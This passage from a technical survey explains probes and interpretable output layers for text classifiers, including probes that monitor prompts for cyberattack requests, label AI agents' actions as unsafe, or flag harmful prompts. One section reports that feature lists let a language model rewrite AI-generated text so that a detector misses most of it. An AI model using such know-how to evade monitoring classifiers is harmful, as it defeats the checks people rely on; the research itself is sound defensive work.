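A linear probe can fit the last three terms but not the first, which is always ¼ or −¼. Adding the product *gn* as a third feature would make the fit exact, which is the idea behind polynomial probes.

The weights of 0.5 and −1.5 are also the Shapley values of the "not good" review. Kernel SHAP's fit missed two of the four scores by 1.5, whereas the probe's error is spread over all four.

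We fit this probe to the network's scores, which is the right choice if we want to know what the hidden layer does. Most probes, including those of Alain and Bengio, learn the true labels instead, and we usually compare only their accuracy, which can hide an interaction. In the table, the probe's score has the same sign as the network's in both cases where the network's score isn't zero, so the probe's accuracy would look perfect on those reviews even though every one of its scores is wrong.

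Accuracy drops only when an interaction changes the right answer, as when a classifier has to handle both "not good" and "not bad".

The probe's result also depends on its training texts. If "not" never occurs without "good" in those texts, the third row of the table drops out, and $2g - 3n$ fits the other three rows exactly. This is the linear two-filter classifier from earlier, so the probe shows no sign of an interaction. For a review with only "not", the probe would give −3 instead of 0.

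A gap in accuracy doesn't prove an interaction either. A single feature may have a nonlinear effect, which a linear probe can't fit. The filters may also work better with the hidden layer they were trained with than with a linear readout. We can separate these explanations by varying the features together, as we did to compute the interaction.

### Whose contributions are they?

A probe has the same form as a linear output layer, so each weight times its activation is an exact contribution. In the classifier's own output layer, these contributions add up to the score that decides the class, but in a probe they add up to a separate score that the network never uses.

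For the "not good" review, the probe assigns +0.5 to "good" and −1.5 to "not". Switching off "not" would raise the probe's score by 1.5 but the network's by 3. In a review with only "not", switching it off would still raise the probe's score by 1.5 but would leave the network's unchanged.

Correlated features make this worse. Suppose two filters respond to the same phrase and always have the same value in the training texts. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same scores:

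| Weights | Contributions when both filters are at 2 | Score when both are at 2 | Score when only the first is at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, −2 | 6, −4 | 2 | 6 |

In the last row, the second filter seems to be evidence for the opposite class. Convexity doesn't single out one of the three probes, because they all have the same training error. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights would produce the equal split, but that result would come from the penalty, not the network. If the filters differ slightly, the weights are determined in principle, but a few more training texts can change them a lot.

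A classifier's own output layer can have arbitrary weights for the same reason. But the classifier uses those weights, so the contributions computed from them still explain its decisions. By contrast, two researchers could train equally accurate probes on the same activations and report different features as important.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe has its own weights and training data, so it may memorise part of the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorisation with activations from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. The probes labelled each word in newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or adjective.

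For comparison, Hewitt and Liang made up a control task. They gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Good" might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can do well only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

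| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to ten combinations of activations | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task, so its advantage on the real task may come from memorising words. Dropout, the most common way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

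Hidden layers were more useful on a harder task, finding the word that another word depends on grammatically. A probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function can't access some information about sentence structure. But selectivity was low for both probes, at 1.9 and 6.6.

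Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The first layer is closer to the input words, so the probe may have relied more on recognising them there.

This last result also shows a weakness of the measure. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because a probe that didn't depend on the activations should learn the task equally well from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe a control accuracy of 75.7% on an untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The control task therefore partly measures how easily a probe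 can recognise words from the activations.

High selectivity is still reassuring, but low selectivity doesn't show that a property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) more cautiously says that with low selectivity, we can't tell whether the probe used spurious features. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, the amount of information needed to transmit the probe and the labels together, and reports that this measure doesn't require tuning the probe.

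Control tasks also need adapting to whole texts. Most reviews occur only once, so a probe trained on a random label for each review would learn nothing it could apply to new reviews. The random labels have to follow something that recurs, such as the product under review. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them by position in a language model's chain of reasoning. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this second control, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detected more than the position.

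*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes on 25 language models, from BERT to models with eight billion parameters. The nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. The probes predicted either a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, or its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked".

Linear and nonlinear probes predicted grammatical form with similar accuracy, about 90% to 100% for the linear probe in English. Selectivity was roughly 0.4 to 0.6. For dictionary form, the nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate at most depths but less selective. Li and Subramani suggest that some of the extra accuracy comes from memorisation.

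The evidence is much clearer for grammatical form. Selectivity for dictionary form was close to zero with either probe, but this is hard to avoid because the word itself mostly determines both its dictionary form and its random label in the control task. Both tasks therefore require the probe to recognise a word and recall its label, and a model that represented words perfectly would make both easy.

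### Information that the network doesn't use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. In the two-filter example, a probe on the pooled features could always detect "not", including in reviews without "good", where "not" has no effect on the score.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations. They train a linear probe for the property, remove the directions the probe relies on, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how much its performance drops.

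The repetition is necessary because a property can lie along many directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Elazar and colleagues removed 264 directions for part of speech.

Removing that many directions could damage any network, so they also removed the same number of random directions. They applied the method to BERT's final layer, where the network predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal:

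| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing the boundary information did not hurt performance. Removing part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085, though six cases are too few to estimate it well.

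The result for phrase boundaries applies to a setting where BERT could see the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy. With the word hidden, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it by 0.8 or 1.5 points. These drops are still small, but slightly larger than those from removing random directions.

Elazar and colleagues point out that the method removes only linear information. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover it with a loss of only about 6 to 13 points. They also note that a probe may rely on anything that correlates with the property, so the removal can take other information with it. To check for this, they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, but only to 73.8% for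 grammatical dependencies, where they had removed 738 directions.

### Probes as text classifiers

These objections matter less when people use the probe itself as the classifier. It then only has to classify texts correctly, not show how the language model works, and the feature contributions explain the score that people act on.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini already computes the activations that a probe reads, so running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt. The results informed the probes that Google has deployed.

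The simplest probe applies a linear layer to each token's activations and averages the results. The attention probes first pass the activations through hidden layers and then take a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. All of the probes in the table learned from short prompts only. The long prompts mostly consisted of code and had up to about a million tokens:

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Test error |
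|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

The test error combines nine measures, including results on short prompts and conversations, and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% when asked to judge the prompts itself.

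The rows differ in pooling as well as in the type of probe, and pooling explains most of the missed attacks in long prompts, so the nonlinear probes' apparent advantage can't be attributed to nonlinearity alone. Averaging reduces the effect of a short request in a huge prompt, as the factor $1/T$ does in a text CNN. Taking a maximum fixes this even for a linear probe, but causes more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues note that pooling over short windows goes back to the text CNNs of Kim and of Collobert and colleagues.

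Other comparisons also vary more than the type of probe. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), probes identify the important steps in a model's reasoning. A linear probe was 73.0% to 77.8% accurate, and a nonlinear one 80.0% to 82.6%. However, the linear probe received activations averaged over all the model's layers, while the nonlinear one received each layer's activations separately.

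Pooling also affects how we can interpret each token's contribution to the score. With a plain average, each token has an exact contribution, as in a class activation map. With an attention probe, we can still split the score for one prompt by token, but the contributions interact because changing one token also changes the weights of all the others.

Even with the plain average, a token's contribution doesn't show what would happen if we deleted the token, because the activations of later tokens depend on it.

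### Splitting a probe's score exactly

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) fully decomposes the score of a probe that labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The records include messages and calls to software tools. The probe is a logistic regression on 2,560 standardised activations from one layer of a language model, with a penalty on large weights.

Instead of zero or an average, the baseline is a matched safe record. For an unsafe record $\tau^+$ and its safe partner $\tau^-$, the contribution of activation *j* is

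$$a_j = u_j\,(\tilde{x}_j^+ - \tilde{x}_j^-)$$

where $u_j$ is the probe's weight and $\tilde{x}_j$ is the standardised activation. As in any linear layer, the 2,560 contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two scores.

A matched baseline makes the question much more specific. In 30 pairs, the two records differed only in the description of the tool the agent used, which lacked information in the unsafe version, so everything in the decomposition must come from that change. In another 258 pairs, both records had the same scenario, but the agent produced harmful content in only one. These pairs are less tightly matched because the wording could differ in other ways.

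Jiao and Anderson averaged the contributions over each set of pairs and counted how many activations, starting with the largest contribution, made up half of the score difference. The count was 23 for tool descriptions and 16 for harmful content. The 23 activations for tool descriptions accounted for only 10.9% of the difference for harmful content, and the 16 for harmful content accounted for 0.7% of the difference for tool descriptions. The probe therefore combines two largely separate sets of evidence in one score, although its training labels did not distinguish them.

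The other activations may still matter even though the numbers are small, because contributions can cancel. For example, contributions of 6, 5, 4 and −5 add up to 10. The first alone exceeds half the total, but the other three are nearly as large in magnitude.

The result also depends on the probe's weights. If several activations carry the same evidence, a different penalty could spread the contribution over more of them without changing the predictions much. Even if we know which 23 activations matter, we still don't know what in the tool description they respond to.

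The feature contributions add up exactly to a linear probe's score even when the probe's prediction is wrong. The average macro-F1 over six data sets was 80.7% when the probe had trained on examples from all six, but 62.6% when each data set was left out of training in turn.

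## Output layers designed to keep contributions readable

The 2,560 contributions to the score of Jiao and Anderson's probe are exact, but few people could interpret so many numbers, especially when most of the activations have no clear meaning. Several groups have therefore designed output layers whose contributions are easier to read. Some keep the layer linear and use fewer features, or features that people can name. Others allow some nonlinearity but keep every term of the score visible.

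### Sparse linear layers

The simplest design keeps the network's own features and sets most of their output weights to zero. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, do this for BERT and for image classifiers. They freeze the network, rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and fit a new linear layer with an elastic-net penalty. For a model that predicts a number $y$ from features $\mathbf{x}$, the fit minimises

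$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - \beta_0 - \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\boldsymbol\beta\big)^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\boldsymbol\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\boldsymbol\beta\|_1\right]$$

For a classifier, a classification loss replaces the squared error. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the sum of the squared weights and the sum of their absolute values.

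The absolute values push weights to exactly zero. Suppose the two filters in our linear classifier are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and the fit without a penalty gives them their usual weights of 1 and −3. With α = 1, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ:

| λ | Weight of "good" | Weight of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
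| 0 | 1 | −3 |

This series of classifiers is the regularisation path. Wong and colleagues compute the path and choose the sparsest classifier whose accuracy is within 5% of the best on validation data. As the table shows, the penalty also shrinks the weights that stay nonzero. The contributions are exact for the new layer, but not for the layer it replaced.

The squared penalty matters when features are redundant. If two filters always have the same value, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give the same scores. Their absolute values add up to 1, 1 and 5, so the absolute-value penalty rules out (3, −2) but is equal for the other two. The squared penalty is smaller for (0.5, 0.5) than for (1, 0), so an elastic net tends to keep both duplicates.

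Wong and colleagues tested the layers on BERT classifiers for movie-review sentences and Wikipedia comments. They measured accuracy with all features, with only the five largest weights, and with all the others:

| Task | Layer | All features | Top five | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment | sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments | dense | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
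| Toxic comments | sparse | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Obscene comments | dense | 80.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Obscene comments | sparse | 77.3% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Insults | dense | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Insults | sparse | 77.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |

The sparse layer lost about one to three points on three tasks and gained more than four on insults. On sentiment, it relied entirely on five features. The five features with the largest weights in the dense sentiment layer were nearly useless alone, and removing them had little effect. A list of the top features would therefore be a poor summary of an ordinary BERT classifier, even though each listed contribution would be correct. The 50% figures are harder to interpret, because a layer that assigns every comment to the same class would also score 50% on balanced data. Removing features may have shifted the scores past the threshold without destroying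 all the information in them.

To see what a feature responds to, Wong and colleagues applied LIME to the sentences that activated it most and drew word clouds of the results. The second most prominent feature for positive sentiment in the dense layer responded to negative words, while the top features in the sparse layer responded to positive ones.

This made it easier to find a bias. Toxic-BERT, a classifier for toxic comments, was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Its developers trained a second version, Debiased-BERT, to correct this. With a sparse layer on Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer appeared as evidence for toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against toxicity. Wong and colleagues then added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the classifier had labelled correctly,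 and the label changed to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. With the original dense layer, it changed for 62.2% of the same comments, so the bias wasn't an artefact of the sparse layer.

They also used the word clouds to change predictions by replacing a word that activated one of a layer's features with a word that had the opposite effect. The replacements reversed 73.1% of the sparse layer's positive predictions and 52.2% of the dense layer's.

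The features themselves are still hard to interpret, because each is one of BERT's outputs and can depend on the whole sentence. A word cloud describes a feature only approximately. Zhao and colleagues' L1 penalty also simplified a text classifier, but it did so by reducing the number of linear regions, and it left a hidden layer in place.

### Concepts with names

A concept bottleneck replaces the network's features with concepts named in advance, such as "overpriced" or "generous portion sizes". The network predicts how strongly each concept applies to a text, and a linear layer computes the class scores from these predictions alone.

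Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build such a classifier in five steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. This produced between 208 and 476 concepts per data set.
2. Score each concept for each training text by the similarity between their sentence embeddings.
3. Set a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept comes from a class other than the text's true class.
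4. Train the language model and a new layer with one unit per concept to reproduce these scores.
5. Apply a ReLU to the units and train a sparse linear output layer on them with an elastic net.

The class score is

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of the unit for concept *j*. Each term in the sum is that concept's exact contribution. The ReLU removes negative activations because it is unclear whether they would mean that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

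| Classifier | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no bottleneck | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Concept bottleneck, all five steps | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck without step 3 | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concepts labelled by a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

With all five steps, the bottleneck's accuracy was within about half a point of an unrestricted classifier's. The last row is Sun and colleagues' version of two earlier methods. They had Llama 3 label the concepts, which took so long that they used only 1,000 texts per data set. Without step 3, their bottleneck was more accurate than this baseline on AG News but less accurate on the other three data sets, although they write that it clearly outperforms the baseline.

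Step 3 is therefore decisive, but it is also the most questionable because it uses the true class. Suppose a happy customer writes that a restaurant is expensive but worth it. "Overpriced" is a concept for negative reviews, so step 3 sets its score to zero even though the review mentions the price. In a negative review, the same sentence would keep its score. So the unit for "overpriced" learns partly whether a review complains about prices and partly whether it is negative.

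This problem is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage by comparing the predicted concept $\hat{C}_j$ with the true one, $C_j$:

$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another, and *Y* is the class. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the prediction for one concept gives more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value would.

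*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes leakage in a model whose concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which raises the score for "male". The contribution of "young" is still exactly its weight times its activation, but the concept's name is misleading. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that with leakage, we can't interpret a predicted value as the probability that the concept is present. Restricting concepts to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

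Leaked information usually helps the classifier, so accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. One test is to give the output layer only concepts that are known to be irrelevant to the task. If it predicts the class better from the learned values of those concepts than from their true values, the learned values must carry other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* extends this test to the whole bottleneck by adding concepts one at a time, starting with the least relevant, and averaging how much better the learned values predict the class than the true values do.

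However, a low leakage score doesn't always mean a design is better. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept-based image classifiers. The standard concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052, and two other designs had about 0.1. The fourth had only 0.002, but it predicted the class directly from the image, so its concepts didn't need to carry any extra information.

Sun and colleagues' tests provide indirect evidence about their concepts. Crowd workers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a concept matched the texts that activated its unit most. The average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for the baseline. But the workers didn't see the unit's lower activations, which leakage could easily affect. In another test, switching off the "overpriced" unit in the Yelp classifier changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these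 reviews (79%) as saying that something was overpriced. The language model may have missed some complaints in the other 564, or the unit may have carried other evidence that those reviews were negative.

A bottleneck also stops restricting the output layer if that layer has another source of information. Sun and colleagues added unnamed units alongside the named ones in a text generator, because a list of concepts isn't enough to generate text. The generator then made little use of the named units. When the researchers set a named unit to a high value, only 21% to 69% of the generated texts matched its concept, depending on the data set. Training the unnamed units not to carry information about the concepts raised this to between 76% and 95%.

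### Linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from a language model's activations, so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. A linear classifier then assigns a weight to each feature, often with an L1 penalty or an elastic net to keep the number of nonzero weights small.

Instead of using the penalty, we can choose the features beforehand. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects the 1, 20 or 100 features whose firing is most informative about the class and fits a logistic regression to them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses no weights. It finds features that fire much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones and uses them directly as detectors on new texts, so we can trace each detection to a feature, a layer and a token.

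The scale of the features also matters, because a penalty on weights favours features with large values, which need only small weights. For a classifier of harmful prompts, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature by its root mean square before fitting an elastic net. It doesn't subtract the mean, so an inactive feature stays at zero and contributes nothing to the score. Full standardisation would make an inactive feature negative, so it would appear in every explanation.

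Dugan and colleagues, whose detector of AI-generated text we met earlier, compared three versions of it with a conventional fine-tuned classifier. The table shows F1 on held-out texts from the same collection as the training data and on two sets of unfamiliar texts:

| Detector | Similar texts | Unfamiliar texts, COLING | Unfamiliar texts, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
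| SAE features of the fine-tuned model | 97.5 | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| SAE features of the original model, SAEs adapted to the task | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| SAE features of the original model, general-purpose SAEs | 91.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| Counts of punctuation, parts of speech, etc. | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The linear layer on the fine-tuned model's SAE features almost matched the fine-tuned classifier on texts similar to the training data and had a slightly higher F1 on unfamiliar ones. However, at a 5% false-alarm rate on RAID, the linear layer caught 61.5% of the AI-generated texts, while the fine-tuned classifier caught 74.9%.

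The versions that used the original model were less accurate on similar texts but much better on the unfamiliar COLING texts. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original model had already learned features of AI-generated text that a linear layer can separate. If so, the advantage may come from leaving the model unchanged rather than from the SAEs. Their comparison doesn't include a plain linear probe on the original model's activations, which would help settle this. They cite earlier studies that found SAE classifiers perform about as well as ordinary probes but no better, and present readability as the main benefit.

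*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and considers why results differ on whether SAE classifiers outperform ordinary probes. In one study that favoured SAE classifiers, the ordinary probes used only the last token's activations. In another, by Kantamneni and colleagues, the apparent advantage of pooled SAE features shrank once the ordinary probes could also pool over the text, using attention. Both studies looked at pooling, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think it explains the whole disagreement. To find the cause, researchers would need to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier in both comparisons.

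Current evidence therefore doesn't show that a linear classifier built on SAE features is more accurate than a good ordinary probe. SAE features can make the classifier easier to read, but this depends on their automatic descriptions, which Dugan and colleagues note tend to be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the available texts contain "Tom" only in that position, the description will probably just be "Tom" and still pass the test. In an informal check, about half of their features had descriptions that were too broad to some degree.

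The descriptions were nonetheless accurate enough to help defeat the detector. When a language model was told only to make AI-generated texts sound more human, at most 8.7% of the predictions changed to "human". When it received a list of the active features and could revise each text three times, 60% to 100% changed, with less than 40% of the tokens edited. This suggests that the lists include most of what the detector relies on, but also shows that readable contributions can be a disadvantage if people have a reason to evade the classifier.

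### One curve per feature

An additive layer drops the requirement that each feature have a constant weight. It gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$s = \beta + f_1(p_1) + f_2(p_2) + \dots + f_d(p_d)$$

Statisticians call this a generalised additive model (GAM). A linear layer is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The contribution of feature *j* is $f_j(p_j)$, which we can read off its curve without knowing the other features. Each curve usually averages zero over the training data, so the contributions measure a difference from the average.

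The earlier formula $s = p_g - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g - 2)$ is an additive layer with one feature. The score rises until "good" reaches 2 and then falls. This could describe a classifier that gives lower scores as praise becomes extreme, a pattern a linear layer couldn't represent.

However, an additive layer can't represent interactions. In the two-filter example, each feature is either on or off, so its curve has only two points, and a straight line can fit those exactly. The best additive fit is therefore the linear probe we calculated before, $0.75 + 0.5g - 1.5n$, which misses each of the four scores by 0.75.

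With text, one solution is to treat whole phrases as features, so that "not good" has its own contribution. This quickly produces too many features. In a small collection of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases occurred only once, too rarely to learn a separate weight for each. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, solve this with a model they call Aug-GAM, also known as Emb-GAM. They run each n-gram through BERT separately, add up the resulting embeddings and fit a single linear layer to the sum:

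$$s = \beta + \mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i \mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(x_i)$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is BERT's embedding of the n-gram $x_i$. Each n-gram's contribution is a single number, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(x_i)$, rather than a curve. After training, we can store these numbers in a dictionary and classify new texts by looking them up and adding them, without running BERT. An n-gram that wasn't in the training data can still get a contribution from its embedding.

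| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of n-grams | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| BERT embeddings of single words | 86.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Aug-GAM | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Moving from single words to n-grams raised accuracy by two to six points, because BERT could then model how neighbouring words affect one another. Fine-tuned BERT, which processes the whole text at once, was another four to six points more accurate. Much of this difference probably comes from interactions between words too far apart to share an n-gram, such as a "not" at the beginning of a long sentence and a word it affects near the end.

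Most texts don't seem to need BERT. Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM for the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT for the rest. Average accuracy fell by only about half a point, and the contribution of each n-gram was known exactly for half of the predictions.

With Aug-GAM, we can see how much each n-gram contributes to the score (say, −2 for "not very good"), but not how BERT computed that number. The dictionary is also very long. The training data for Emotion, a data set of tweets, contained more than 200,000 three-word phrases.

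### Visible interactions: polynomial layers

A polynomial layer keeps interactions but gives each of them its own term. When we treat the filters as on or off, our classifier with a hidden layer already has this form:

$$s = 2g - 3gn$$

The −3 that Shapley values divide between the two filters stays visible here as a joint effect.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, apply this idea to a language model's activations. Their truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) starts with a linear probe and adds terms for pairs of activations, then groups of three, and so on:

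$$s = w^{[0]} + \sum_i w^{[1]}_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w^{[2]}_{ij}\, z_i z_j + \sum_{i,j,l} w^{[3]}_{ijl}\, z_i z_j z_l + \dots$$

where $z_i$ is an activation averaged over all tokens in the prompt. "Truncated" means that we can stop after any order and still have a working classifier.

With 4,000 activations, the pairs alone would need 16 million weights and the groups of three 64 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build the terms of order *k* from a small number *R* of directions $\mathbf{u}_r$ in the space of activations:

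$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\,(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_r)^k$$

Each direction gives one weighted sum of the activations, which the classifier raises to the power *k*. With the 64 directions that they use, each order needs only about 256,000 weights for 4,000 activations. We can still recover the exact contribution of any pair of different activations by multiplying out the squares:

$$c_{ij} = 2 z_i z_j \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\,u_{ir}\,u_{jr}$$

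The researchers train the classifier one order at a time. They train the linear probe first, then keep its weights fixed while the pair terms learn to correct its errors. The pair terms then stay fixed while the next order learns, and so on. When they trained all orders together instead, the shortened versions of the classifier were unreliable.

### Results on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues trained TPCs with terms up to the fifth order on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to get around safety measures. It has about 86,800 prompts for training and 1,700 for testing. They used activations from four language models and compared TPCs with linear probes, bilinear probes, which contain only pair terms, and MLPs, which have ordinary hidden layers. The table shows F1 on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs:

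| Classifier | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear probe | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| TPC, fifth order | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The TPC was slightly better than the MLP for every language model, so limiting the nonlinearity to polynomial terms didn't reduce accuracy. But all the nonlinear terms together improved on the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points, and the bilinear probe did best with Llama. Such small differences could change with another set of 1,700 prompts. The gains were larger on validation prompts taken from the training collection for Qwen3 and Llama, but smaller for the other two models. With Qwen3, F1 rose from 95.77 to 97.62 on the validation prompts but barely rose on the test prompts, so most of what the probe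 learned through the extra terms didn't help on the test prompts. Oldfield and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% over linear probes for some language models and categories of harmful prompts.

The classifier can also stop early. It computes the linear score first and adds higher-order terms only while the probability is too close to 0.5. This often gave about the same F1 as the full polynomial, with only slightly more computation on average than a linear probe. Stopping early also simplifies the contributions, because if the classifier stops after the linear score, each activation has an exact contribution and there are no interactions.

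### What the terms of a polynomial mean

Each term in a TPC is exact, but the division into terms depends on where the features have their zero and how the classifier was trained. We can write the score of the "not good" review in several ways:

| Version | Constant | "good" | "not" | Pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off is 0, on is 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Off is −½, on is ½ | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1 |
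| Off is 0, on is 1, linear part trained first | +0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −2.25 | −1 |

The first two rows describe the same function, but moving the zero point changes the pair's contribution from −3 to −0.75. Zero has a natural meaning for an n-gram filter but not for most activations in a language model, so a pair's contribution in a language model is usually hard to interpret without a deliberately chosen baseline.

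For the last row, we trained the classifier to match our four scores in the order that Oldfield and colleagues use. The linear probe is trained first and fixed at $0.75 + 0.5g - 1.5n$, and then the second order adds $0.75g^2 + 0.75n^2 - 2.25gn$. (In the table, the contributions of "good" and "not" include their squared terms.) This gives the right score whenever at least one filter is on. When both are off, every second-order term is zero, so the score stays at the probe's 0.75 instead of 0. The pair term's coefficient is −2.25 rather than −3 because the linear part already accounts for some of the interaction.

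A polynomial is also a different function from a ReLU network, even if their outputs match on some inputs. With the filters' actual values, $s = p_g - 1.5\,p_g p_n$ matches the network on all four combinations in the example. But when both filters have the value 1, the network's score is 1 and the polynomial's is −0.5. For a review with strong praise and no negation ($p_g = 3$, $p_n = 0$), the polynomial gives a sensible 3, while the network gives 0. So although we can read a polynomial classifier's interactions directly, they don't explain a network with hidden layers that happens to make the same predictions.

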